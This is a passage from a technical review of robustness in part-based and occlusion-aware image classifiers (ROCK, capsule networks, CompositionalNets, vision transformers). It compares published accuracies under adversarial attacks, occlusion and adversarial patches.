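| Away from correct labels | 35.5 | 9.4 | 41.9 |
| Background | 33.1 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
| Importance | 28.2 | 8.7 | 29.0 |

After adversarial training, the importance attack is far stronger than the other four, which target the part maps. With only those four, Li and colleagues would have reported an accuracy of about 40% instead of 29%. Part of the gap may arise because they had trained the model against the random attack. The importance attack is also the only one of the five aimed at the class score, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attack on the part maps is inefficient because it causes some errors that do not change the label.

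Li and colleagues report the lowest accuracy under any single attack. AutoAttack uses a stricter count, in which an image must survive every attack. Accuracy under all five attacks would probably be below 28.2% by that count, because the random attack and the importance attack are unlikely to succeed on exactly the same images.

They also ran AutoAttack. Three of its four attacks need a gradient, so they used the gradient from the strongest adaptive attack. At 1/255, accuracy on Pascal-Part-C was 23.3% for ROCK and between 2.7% and 3.9% for the three whole-image networks. At 2/255, it was 5.7% for ROCK and zero for the others. ROCK has a clear advantage, but both budgets are tiny, and the usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. A shift of one brightness step in 255 changed ROCK's answer on more than two thirds of the images it had classified correctly, and a shift of two steps changed it on over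 90%.

ROCK's accuracy was 4.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 1.5-point difference for the whole-image network with the same backbone. ROCK's larger drop suggests that PGD had missed more of its errors.

### Does the matching step inflate the figures?

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), co-written by two of ROCK's inventors, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, states that the non-differentiable step could have led to an overestimate of robustness. Li, Liu and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for designing a different model. The concern applies particularly to the ablation, because PGD can directly attack the smooth score in the versions without rules, whereas adding the rules makes the gradient incomplete. Accuracy is eight points higher with the rules, but the ablation cannot show how much of that rise is real and how much comes from a weaker attack.

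To check for this, Li and colleagues used three black-box attacks that need only the model's outputs. Accuracies on Pascal-Part-C were as follows.

| Attack and budget | Best whole-image network | ROCK |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, 8/255 | 10.8 | 52.3 |
| NES, 8/255 | 11.3 | 51.3 |
| RayS, 2/255 | 36.3 | 46.1 |
| RayS, 4/255 | 12.2 | 22.5 |

SPSA and NES estimate a gradient by randomly changing all the pixel values slightly and measuring how the score changes, using 5,120 queries per image here. The pixel changes were typically 0.001 on the 0–1 scale, about a quarter of one brightness step. Changes that small will seldom make two parts touch or separate, so these attacks probably detected only the smooth part of the score, which the importance attack could already use. That would explain why ROCK's lead of 40 points under SPSA and NES shrinks to about 10 under RayS.

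RayS is a better test because it uses only the predicted label and looks for the direction in which the smallest perturbation changes that label, but it is a weak attack. At 2/255 it left ROCK with 46.1% accuracy, whereas the adaptive attacks had reduced it to 8.6%. It also left a whole-image network with 36.3%, although PGD had reduced that network to zero.

The query attacks address only part of the criticism. They did much worse than the adaptive attacks, which is evidence that the gradients are not badly misleading, as it was for Sitawarin and colleagues' model. The RayS results also confirm that ROCK is harder to fool than the whole-image networks when the attack doesn't use gradients. But the query attacks miss most of the errors within the budget, so they cannot show whether the 23.3% under AutoAttack is close to the true figure.

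Some of ROCK's resistance to transferred attacks apparently came from being built differently from the substitute, the network used to make the adversarial images. On Pascal-Part-C, ROCK had 50.0% accuracy on images that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 at 8/255, but 29.5% on images made on a whole-image network with ROCK's own backbone. An attacker could match ROCK's design more closely by training a part segmenter as the substitute, which Li and colleagues did not try.

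A stronger test would attack the links directly. One could replace the yes-or-no check with a graded measure, such as the probability of the weakest cell on the best path between two parts, and use PGD to lower it for the true class while raising it for a false one. The random attack is cruder because it breaks up regions everywhere at once, which uses some of the perturbation budget on links that do not matter.

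### Capsule networks

A similar problem had already appeared in capsule networks, another attempt to make a network represent how parts form a whole. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length is the probability that some part or object is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and orientation. Each lower capsule uᵢ predicts what each higher capsule j should look like:

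ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

These predictions are called votes. The learned matrix Wᵢⱼ can represent the spatial relation between part and whole. If an eye and a mouth both predict a face in the same place and at the same angle, their votes agree. A step called routing then repeatedly gives more weight to votes that agree with the combined result. In a jumbled face, the votes should disagree, and the face capsule should stay short.

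Early tests suggested that capsule networks resist attack better than convolutional ones. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, at first found the same on CIFAR-10, where PGD with a budget of about 8/255 left a capsule network with 17.3% accuracy and reduced a comparable convolutional network to zero. They suspected that the repeated routing step was obscuring the gradient, so they skipped it and attacked the plain average of the votes. When they tested the altered images on the complete capsule network, its accuracy fell to 4.83%.

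Routing in the capsule network and the link check in ROCK both decide whether the parts fit together. Most of the capsule network's apparent robustness disappeared when an attack from outside the group that invented the architecture bypassed routing. This does not prove that ROCK would lose as much, since its importance attack already leaves out the link check in a similar way, but it shows how misleading an initial robustness figure can be.

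Other comparisons give mixed results. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, matched capsule and convolutional networks for accuracy on clean images, then measured the average perturbation size needed to fool each. Under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack, the capsule network needed larger changes than the convolutional one on handwritten digits (1.82 against 1.40) but smaller ones on CIFAR-10 (0.23 against 0.37). They concluded that capsule networks are in general no harder to fool. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, concluded that capsule networks are harder to fool than a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. Given the vote attack, a result in favour of capsules is convincing only if the networks were tested with an attack that bypasses the routing.

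Li and colleagues also cite Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, as evidence about adversarial attacks, but that paper tested other kinds of robustness and left adversarial robustness as an open question. Its result on arrangement is still relevant. The researchers trained networks on upright digits and tested them on rotated, sheared, stretched and shifted ones. The original capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network its inventors had compared it with scored 66%, but a simpler convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image scored 94%. The capsule network's original advantage had therefore come from a weak baseline. In a simplified capsule network, adding routing, the step that checks agreement between parts, lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 90.1%.

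### After adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the comparison between ROCK and whole-image networks more useful, because the budgets are realistic and every model has some robustness to measure. Li and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and TRADES-AWP, a stronger version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The middle column shows the highest figure among their three whole-image networks, one of which has about four times as many weights as ROCK.

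| Images | Training | Whole-image, same backbone | Whole-image, best | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C | ordinary | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| Pascal-Part-C | TRADES | 25.2 | 25.9 | 27.6 |
| Pascal-Part-C | TRADES-AWP | 25.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 |
| PartImageNet-C | ordinary | 10.4 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| PartImageNet-C | TRADES | 8.1 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| PartImageNet-C | TRADES-AWP | 11.1 | 13.6 | 17.6 |

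The 19-point lead at 1/255 shrinks to 1.3 points with ordinary adversarial training. At 4/255 on Pascal-Part-C, ordinary ResNet-50 is slightly ahead, at 49.5% to 49.0%. With TRADES-AWP, the gain over the same backbone is 6 or 6.5 points, and even the larger network scores lower. Sitawarin and colleagues, whose model has no rules, also found a small gain with ordinary adversarial training and a larger one with TRADES.

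That similarity makes it doubtful that the linkage rules are responsible. Li and colleagues did not repeat their ablation on adversarially trained models, so nobody knows what the rules contribute at these budgets. With TRADES and its variants, ROCK labelled too many cells as background, so the researchers divided its background probability by the square root of the number of classes, about 11 for PartImageNet-C. Only ROCK received this adjustment. ROCK has fewer than half the weights of ResNet-50 but needs about twice the computation because it keeps a finer grid.

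### Touching compared with Biederman's relations

Linkage captures little of what Biederman meant by the arrangement of parts. It records only whether two parts touch in the image, whereas Biederman's relations also cover relative size, position and the kind of join. He chose relations that, like geons, an observer can judge from almost any viewpoint without measuring.

Knowing only that two parts touch cannot distinguish a mug from a bucket, because both have a curved handle touching a cylinder. ROCK could still tell them apart, but only because it would have separate labels for "mug's handle" and "bucket's handle", and the segmenter would have to assign those labels correctly.

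The rules for PartImageNet-C have the same limitation. Li and colleagues wrote one list for each broad group of categories. A bird's head, wings, tail and feet must each touch its body, as must a fish's head, fins and tail. All birds share one list, so the rules cannot help distinguish one kind of bird from another, and the lists for different groups differ mainly in the names of the parts. The rules check that the segmenter has found a coherent animal but provide little information about which animal it is.

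Parts can also touch in a photograph without being joined in the world. When a horse turns to look back, its head can overlap its hind leg in the image. A fence post can have the opposite effect, separating the horse's head from its body in the image. Biederman's relations describe how the solids themselves meet, so a system that recovered them would avoid some mistakes about which parts are joined. However, no one has a reliable way to recover these relations from photographs.

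Some of the richer relations might also be harder to attack than a link, which can depend on a narrow line of cells, as in the bird example. Whether one part lies above another depends on where most of their cells are, so an attacker would have to relabel a large area to reverse it. The same is true of relative size when one part is much larger than the other. The place where a handle joins a cylinder, which separates the mug from the bucket, would be more fragile because it also depends on a few cells. Testing this would require parts with shared labels, so that the classifier has to use their arrangement.

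### Checking the parts against the label

A less ambitious use of parts is to check the whole-image network's answer rather than replace the network. Mumuni and Mumuni argue that defences based only on data cannot detect when a prediction is illogical, and that prior knowledge could make this possible. For example, if a network labels a photograph "bird" but a separate detector finds two wheels, a saddle and handlebars, the mismatch indicates an error.

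UnMask, the 2020 defence that Sitawarin and colleagues criticised for lacking an adaptive test, works this way. After raising an alarm, it also relabels the image as the class whose expected parts fit best. It checks only which parts are present and ignores their arrangement, so a bicycle with its wheels on top would pass.

A traffic-sign system by Gürel and colleagues (2021) uses rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal". As Li and colleagues describe it, several independent models run alongside the main network and supply the knowledge, whereas ROCK applies its rules to the output of a single network. Separate models help if one perturbation does not fool them all. Traffic signs suit this approach unusually well because the law fixes their shape, colour and wording, but no such standard exists for objects such as dogs.

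Any check of this kind adds a condition that the attacker can include in the optimisation. For example, one detector for capsule networks redraws the image from the capsule of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the input. Its threshold accepts 95% of clean images. The attack on it first changes the predicted class, then adjusts the perturbation to reduce the difference. Gu, Wu and Tresp combined this method with their vote attack and got past the detector.

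An attacker could attack a part check in the same way, by using a single perturbation to raise both the network's score for "bird" and the part detector's score for wings. How hard this is depends on how robust the part detector is. Without adversarial training, Sitawarin and colleagues' segmenter failed under attack, so a check that relied on such a detector would stop only attackers who did not know about the check.

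## Recognising occluded objects by setting the occluder aside

ROCK cannot distinguish a hidden part from a missing one. If a branch covers a bird's legs, the rule that links them to the torso contributes nothing, and the model cannot record that the branch is the reason. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced the CompositionalNet, a classifier that accounts for occlusion by comparing two explanations at every position in the image, either that the position shows the object or that it shows something in front of the object. A longer article with the same main title (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested the design with stronger networks and on more kinds of object.

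### A dictionary of patterns and a template for each class

A CompositionalNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and replaces the layers that choose the class. The convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what the network has detected around each position. The CompositionalNet scales every vector to length 1, so only its direction matters.

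It then clusters the vectors from all the training images. Each cluster centre μₖ is a direction that occurs often, and it usually corresponds to a recognisable pattern, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. Together the centres form a dictionary. The von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions, gives the likelihood of a feature vector f under entry k of the dictionary:

p(f | μₖ) = exp( σ · (μₖ · f) ) / Z(σ)

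Here μₖ · f is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and Z(σ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number σ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the angle grows. Kortylewski and colleagues used σ = 30, so a vector with a cosine of 0.9 is about 20 times (e³) as likely as one with a cosine of 0.8.

The next step is a template for each class, which records where in the image each pattern tends to appear. At position i, entry k has a weight αᵢₖ, and the weights at each position add up to 1:

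p(fᵢ | class) = Σₖ αᵢₖ · p(fᵢ | μₖ)

For cars seen from the side, entries that respond to wheels have large weights at the bottom left and bottom right. A car seen from the front needs different weights, so each class has four templates. The program groups the training images of a class by which entries respond where. These groups correspond roughly to viewpoints, although nobody labels the viewpoints.

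### Object against occluder

The program learns a separate model of the occluder from photographs that contain none of the target objects. This model uses the same dictionary, but its weights are the same at every position because an occluder can appear anywhere. Kortylewski and colleagues used five such models, some better suited to plain surfaces and others to textured ones, and took the best-fitting one at each position.

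The score adds up, over all positions, the larger of the object term and the occluder term. Leaving out a fixed allowance for how common occlusion is, the score of one template is

score = Σᵢ max( log p(fᵢ | class), log p(fᵢ | occluder) )

The score of a class is the highest among its four templates.

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph with four positions shows a car whose right half is behind a hedge. The table gives log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero are better.

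| | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car template | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −20 |
| Bus template | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −18 |
| Occluder model | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | – |
| Car, with occluder term | −1 | −1 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −11 |
| Bus, with occluder term | −4 | −4 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −17 |

Without the occluder term, the bus wins with a score of −18 to the car's −20, because it fits the hedge less badly, even though it fits the visible half worse. With the occluder term, the hedge lowers both scores equally, so the result depends only on the visible half, and the car wins with −11 to the bus's −17.

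The occluder term limits how much any one position can count against a class, but not how much it can count in favour of one. Suppose the car stood behind a crate that looked like the side of a bus, so that the bus template scored −1 at each hidden position. The bus would then win with a score of −10 to the car's −11. The method therefore works best when the occluder doesn't resemble part of any class, but an adversarial patch can be designed to do so.

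Training needs only class labels, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues needed outlines of parts. It minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_class + γ₁ · L_dictionary + γ₂ · L_template

L_class penalises wrong labels. L_dictionary keeps the dictionary entries close to feature vectors that actually occur. L_template makes the templates assign a high likelihood to the features of their class, skipping positions that the model has attributed to an occluder. The last two are called generative losses because they train the model to describe the features rather than only separate the classes.

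### Results on vehicles

Kortylewski and colleagues first tested models trained only on unoccluded images by pasting occluders onto photographs of vehicles from PASCAL3D+. ResNeXt, a convolutional network related to ResNet, and the CompositionalNet built on it both classified 99.7% of unoccluded vehicles correctly. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, their accuracies in per cent were as follows:

| Occluder | ResNeXt | CompositionalNet |
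|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 68.0 | 90.3 |
| Boxes of random noise | 62.8 | 83.8 |
| Textured boxes | 51.2 | 84.7 |
| Cut-out objects | 55.9 | 83.3 |

They also tested real occlusion, using vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The averages below give equal weight to unoccluded vehicles and three levels of occlusion.

| Training images | ResNeXt, average | CompositionalNet, average | ResNeXt, 60–80% hidden | CompositionalNet, 60–80% hidden |
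|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+, unoccluded | 87.7 | 93.5 | 75.3 | 87.7 |
| COCO, unoccluded | 88.5 | 94.8 | 73.9 | 91.8 |
| COCO, with pasted occluders | 94.1 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 |

The first row is the hardest test because the training images came from a different collection and showed no occlusion. The CompositionalNet leads by almost six points there. In the last row, pasting all four kinds of occluder onto the training images made the training set five times as large, and the lead shrinks to 0.9 points. Only 73 test images have 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, so the difference between 91.8% and 89.0% is two images.

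Pasting occluders onto training images takes no hand labelling and gave ResNeXt most of the new architecture's benefit. The architecture helps a weaker network more. With VGG, an older design, training on pasted occluders brought the ordinary network to 90.6% and a CompositionalNet that combines two VGG layers to 94.4%. The kind of occluder also matters, since CutOut, a common technique that blanks out random squares, raised the ordinary VGG from 82.4% to only 88.3%.

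### A hundred ImageNet classes

The advantage is smaller for objects other than vehicles. Kortylewski and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto images from 100 ImageNet classes and compared a CompositionalNet, trained without occluders, with a ResNeXt trained with CutOut.

| Share of object hidden | ResNeXt with CutOut | CompositionalNet |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| 20–40% | 53.0 | 56.1 |
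| 40–60% | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| 60–80% | 10.5 | 16.0 |

Under the heaviest occlusion, the CompositionalNet is right 1.5 times as often as ResNeXt, but it still misclassifies 84% of the images. It also loses about three percentage points of accuracy when nothing is hidden.

Even light occlusion lowered the CompositionalNet's accuracy by 38 points, whereas the same kind of occluder had lowered it by less than two on vehicles. The number of classes is only part of the reason, since accuracy under light occlusion was still about 70% with 25 classes. Four fixed templates suit a car better than a cat, because a car has the same outline whenever it is seen from the same side, while a cat may be curled up or stretching. Kortylewski and colleagues expected gains from better models of animals and other objects that bend.

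The templates also have to line up with the object. When the researchers used CompositionalNets to locate vehicles as well as name them, a standard box-proposal program often framed only the visible part of the vehicle, which misplaced the template. On COCO vehicles, average precision across unoccluded images and three levels of occlusion was 48.4% with those boxes and 70.3% when the model estimated the corners of the full box from the visible parts.

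### What the generative losses contribute

An ablation on the PASCAL3D+ vehicles separates the architecture from the way it is trained. The averages cover all occluders and levels.

| Model | Average | 60–80% hidden by objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 83.4 | 55.9 |
| CompositionalNet, class loss only | 84.4 | 58.3 |
| with template loss | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| with dictionary loss | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| with both | 94.1 | 83.3 |

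With the class loss alone, the CompositionalNet is hardly better than ResNeXt, although it still has templates and an occluder model. It is even worse than it was straight after clustering, when it averaged 87.0%. A likely reason is that the class loss changes the templates in whatever way separates unoccluded training images, so they no longer describe the features that objects produce. The comparison between object and occluder works only if the features of both are described well. By contrast, Sitawarin and colleagues' architecture kept all its adversarial accuracy when they removed the extra loss.

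Every version in the ablation includes the occluder model, so the table does not show how much that model contributes. Some indirect evidence comes from how accurately CompositionalNets locate occluders. A version built on an earlier layer of VGG located them better than one built on the last layer, and it also classified vehicles more accurately when objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle (88.1% against 72.8%). But three versions built on the last layers of different networks located such occluders about equally well, even though the ResNeXt version's classification accuracy was over ten points higher than that of the other two.

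Kortylewski and colleagues concluded that a network can cope with occlusion either by finding the occluder and discounting it, or by computing features that change little when something covers part of the object. The two approaches partly conflict, because an occluder that barely changes the features is hard to locate from them. The team suspected that the ResNeXt version, their best on real photographs, relied more on such stable features.

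### Learned patterns are not geons

The dictionary entries resemble geons in that many classes share them. In the ImageNet experiments, 512 or 1,024 entries served up to 100 classes, while Li, Liu and colleagues' part labels were nearly all specific to one category.

Dictionary entries are otherwise quite different from geons, because an entry is a cluster of similar-looking image patches, whereas a geon is a solid. Entries in the vehicle dictionaries responded to an aeroplane's tail fin, the side of a school bus and the number sticker on a racing car. Biederman would have counted the sticker as a surface marking, not a solid. The training doesn't favour nonaccidental properties, so a new paint scheme could change which entries respond even if every geon stayed the same.

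The templates also represent arrangement differently, giving each pattern an expected position in the image frame, while Biederman's relations hold between parts, such as a cone above a brick. Expected positions are enough to tell a mug from a bucket, because the handle would be in a different place in each template. ROCK's test of whether parts touch cannot make this distinction. But the template score treats positions as independent once the template is fixed. If the whole object shifts within the frame, every part is in the wrong place, although the relations between parts have not changed.

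### A test on real occlusion with other classes

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, gave CompositionalNets a harder test. They cut 88,000 images of objects in 23 classes from videos of real occlusion. Most of the classes are animals because they dropped the boat and vehicle classes for lack of unoccluded examples. All the networks learned first from ImageNet and then from unoccluded images of the 23 classes. Twenty people classified part of the test set, and the researchers excluded two whose scores were unusually low. The table gives accuracy on that part, which has 184 images per column. Swin is a transformer, and Mixup trains a network on blends of two images.

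| | Unoccluded | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The CompositionalNet, the only network in the table designed for occlusion, did worst at every level. Kassaw and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of scenes and classes. The CompositionalNet was already behind VGG on unoccluded images, so its templates seem to have fitted these classes badly to begin with. Kassaw and colleagues cite the original design, which used VGG, and the later ResNeXt version might have done better. But the CompositionalNet also lost slightly more points than VGG under heavy occlusion, on both this sample and the full test set, so it showed no special resistance to occlusion.

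In general, the networks that did best on unoccluded images also did best on occluded ones. Kassaw and colleagues infer that improving ordinary accuracy is a way to improve accuracy under occlusion. That is good practical advice, but the vehicle results show that the pattern doesn't always hold. ResNeXt and its CompositionalNet were equally accurate on unoccluded vehicles, but their accuracy differed greatly on occluded ones.

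### Transformers with missing patches

Transformers can learn to give an occluder little weight without having a model of occluders. At each layer, a calculation called attention determines how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blanked out randomly chosen patches of ImageNet images. With half of the patches gone, a small transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of images correctly, while a ResNet-50 of similar size scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90% gone, a larger DeiT still scored 37%, and its later layers attended mostly to the patches that remained.

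This test favours transformers. The blanked squares matched the patches the transformer divides the image into, so every other patch reached it intact. A convolutional network's filters slide across the borders of the squares and respond to edges that aren't part of the scene. ResNet-50 probably fell to chance accuracy more because of those edges than because of missing information, since the same kind of network was right on 58.7% of Kassaw and colleagues' images with over half of the object hidden, though it had only 23 classes to choose from. Blanking scattered patches also leaves a bit of almost every part of the object visible.

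Not all transformers share the advantage. When Kassaw and colleagues pasted white boxes over up to half of the object, DeiT's accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 85.4%, while that of ViT, the original vision transformer, fell from 80.0% to 41.1%. ViT did much better when real obstacles hid part of the object (65.9%). DeiT and ViT have nearly the same architecture, so the difference probably lies in how they were trained.

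### How close networks come to people

The best networks are now close to human accuracy at recognising objects partly hidden by solid, natural obstacles. In Kassaw and colleagues' test, Swin with Mixup scored less than three percentage points below people at both levels of occlusion, a gap within the margin of error for 184 images.

The gap between people and models is wider when the object is visible through holes in the occluder, as through a fence or leaves. Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with grids and slanting lines and found that Swin fell further behind people than with solid boxes covering the same area. Squares of four pixels or less reduced its accuracy more than larger ones. They attribute this to fine occluders contaminating every patch, whereas large ones cover some patches completely and leave others clean.

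Given enough time, people seem to recognise objects with scattered gaps more easily than objects with missing parts, as in Biederman's experiment with line drawings shown for 200 milliseconds. Networks do better with missing parts, which suggests that they are worse than people at joining up the fragments of a part.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability by reducing pictures of everyday objects to scattered fragments of their outlines and asking 50 people and over 1,000 networks to choose among 12 categories. According to their fitted curves, people are right about 52% of the time when 35% of the fragments remain. The average network is right about 11% of the time, close to the 8% expected from guessing, and about 35% of the time after its last layer is trained further on fragmented images. People and networks both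 did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the contour than when they were dots, as one would expect if they join lines by smooth continuation.

The networks differed greatly. The size of the training set explained most of the difference (a correlation of 0.81), and architecture mattered little. Networks trained on about five billion images came closer to people, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, almost matched people. Networks can therefore learn an ability that Biederman treated as a basic step of human vision from a large amount of data, without a built-in representation of parts.

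People and networks with similar accuracy can still recognise occluded objects in different ways. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, covered half of each of 80 images with horizontal stripes that were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the background. The 165 participants saw a striped image and then an unstriped one, for 150 milliseconds each, and said whether the two showed the same class. They were right 87.4% of the time with black stripes and 85.5% with background colours. The older convolutional networks, which had to choose among 1,000 classes, did worst with black stripes. The difference for people is small and the tasks were not the same, but the opposite effects make sense. Stripes that match the scene make it harder for a person to see where the object ends, while black stripes add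 strong edges that a convolutional network may treat as features of the object.

King and colleagues also changed CutOut to fill its squares with colours from the image. On test images with occluders of that kind, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 65.7%. Training with ordinary black CutOut gave 62.3%, little better than the 61.6% with neither kind of CutOut. The pasted occluders that worked so well for ResNeXt were more varied, which may be why they also helped with real obstacles.

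### Large pretrained models

Models trained on huge collections of captioned images from the internet have probably seen a lot of natural occlusion, but they still have trouble with fine occluders. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* tests nine such models on 18 kinds of vehicle. It measures robustness as the average accuracy over 21 levels of occlusion, from none to complete, divided by clean accuracy. One strong model scored 60% for snow and 62% for rain, but 77% to 81% for a sliding screen, vertical bars and a coarse grid. When about 80% of the image was covered, bars lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points and rain lowered it by 60.

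Architecture did matter here. Two models from the original CLIP project, a transformer and a convolutional network, had the same clean accuracy and a similar number of weights, but the transformer scored 60% with snow while the convolutional network scored 38%. Their scores were nearly equal with the sliding screen. Larger models were also more robust. In one family, the average score over all five occluders rose from 56% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest, though the largest also received images at twice the resolution.

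According to the study, adapting a model to the task can make it less robust. Training a new final layer on labelled vehicles raised one model's clean accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0% but lowered its snow score from 54% to 36%. However, the model's average accuracy in snow did not fall. The snow score is relative to clean accuracy, and multiplying the two gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it.

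How a model is pretrained also affects tasks other than naming objects. *PoseBench* (2026) measures how well a model's features capture an object's pose. With less than a quarter of the object visible, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, lost the least performance, and transformers trained on class labels were among those that lost the most. Estimates of orientation stay fairly accurate until about half of the object is hidden. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, accuracy fell only from 80% to 75% as a black rectangle grew to cover 40% of the box around the object, but it was 44% at 70% coverage and 20% at 80%. In robot control, *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) reports that most existing models that act on images and instructions succeed much less often as obstacles hide more of the object the robot must handle.

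Naming a hidden object is also easier than reasoning about what is hidden. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 multimodal language models on whether an object was partly covered, by how much, and what the complete object looked like. Many did no better than guessing on the first question, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was well behind the three people who took the test. GPT-4o nearly matched people on fragmented outlines, but *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) found that it miscounted objects in a regular pattern when something covered part of the pattern. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the measured gap is probably out of date. The results still show that a model can recognise an occluded object without representing the occlusion, whereas a CompositionalNet produces a map of the occluder along with the label.

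Another approach fills in the hidden part before classifying the object. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), a language model describes what is probably behind the occluder, an image generator draws it, and CLIP names the completed object. This produced more recognisable objects than generators without the description. However, the description depends on a guess about what the object is. If the language model mistakes the visible half of a car for a bus, the generator may draw the rest of a bus, and CLIP would then probably label it a bus. A CompositionalNet avoids this risk by leaving the hidden area blank.

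In all of these tests, the occluder was there by chance or the researchers placed it without trying to cause a particular error. When an attacker designs the occluder's contents, the ranking of networks by robustness can reverse. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that DeiT is harder to mislead than ResNet when natural noise corrupts a patch of the image, but easier to mislead when the patch is adversarial.

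## Adversarial patches

An ordinary occluder, such as a hedge in front of a car, removes evidence for the true class. An adversarial patch can do the same if it covers part of the object, but it can also add evidence for a false class. The toaster sticker, for example, changed the label while the whole banana stayed in view. To resist patches, a classifier must therefore cope with missing parts and also disregard strong signals that do not come from the object.

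CompositionalNets might be able to ignore an adversarial patch, because their occluder model can treat any position that fits the object badly as occluded. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested whether this still works when an attacker designs the occluder.

### Black-box patches on vehicles

The evaluation used two attacks that only query the model. Texture PatchAttack (TPA) starts with a dictionary of textures, each optimised to produce a particular class. For each image, it trains a small network by reinforcement learning to pick a texture, cut out a piece and choose where to paste it. Sparse-RS searches at random for a good position and pixel values over 10,000 steps, without a dictionary.

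The table compares three networks: an ordinary VGG-16, a VGG-16 with adversarial training on patches, and a CompositionalNet built on VGG-16. The test images show vehicles from PASCAL3D+, with patches covering up to 10% of each image. The adversarial training used a simpler attack than either of the two in the test, because training against a stronger one would have taken too much computation. The last three columns show the attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that it made the network misclassify.

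| Network | Clean accuracy | TPA, one patch | TPA, four patches | Sparse-RS, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 96.0 | 34.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| CompositionalNet | 98.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.0 |

The CompositionalNet, which was trained without patches, still classified about 80% of all images correctly under Sparse-RS, compared with 24% for the adversarially trained network and less than 1% for the ordinary network. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, Sparse-RS succeeded against the CompositionalNet only 5.8% of the time.

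The model's map of occluded positions usually showed where the patch was. In one image, the attack pasted pictures of wheels onto the vehicle, and the model treated them as an occluder, probably because its templates include wheels only in certain places.

Attacks with more or larger patches succeeded much more often. When TPA split the same total area into eight patches, its success rate against the CompositionalNet rose from 7.8% to 49.2%. With half of the image covered, the rate was 71.8%. The adversarially trained network failed about 96% of the time in both cases.

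### Traffic signs that differ by a digit

The CompositionalNet did much worse on German traffic signs. Its clean accuracy was only 61.7%, because it confused speed-limit signs, which have the same shape and colours and differ only in their digits. (A rule such as "a stop sign is octagonal" would not help here either, since all speed-limit signs are round.)

Cosgrove and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, part-based fine-tuning, trains the network to predict the class from the features at the single position that gives the most confident prediction. This adds entries to the dictionary for particular signs, such as the "70" sign. The second runs an ordinary network first and uses the CompositionalNet only if the ordinary network's confidence is below a threshold.

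The patches covered 1% of the image, and the test set had 1,000 images. The last column shows accuracy under Sparse-RS, calculated as clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

| Network | Clean accuracy | TPA success | Sparse-RS success | Accuracy under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 7.0 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 95.5 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 19.7 |
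| CompositionalNet | 61.7 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| with part-based fine-tuning | 75.9 | 40.6 | 64.2 | 27.2 |
| also with ordinary network, threshold 0.99 | 85.1 | 36.4 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
| also with ordinary network, threshold 0.95 | 93.0 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 22.5 |

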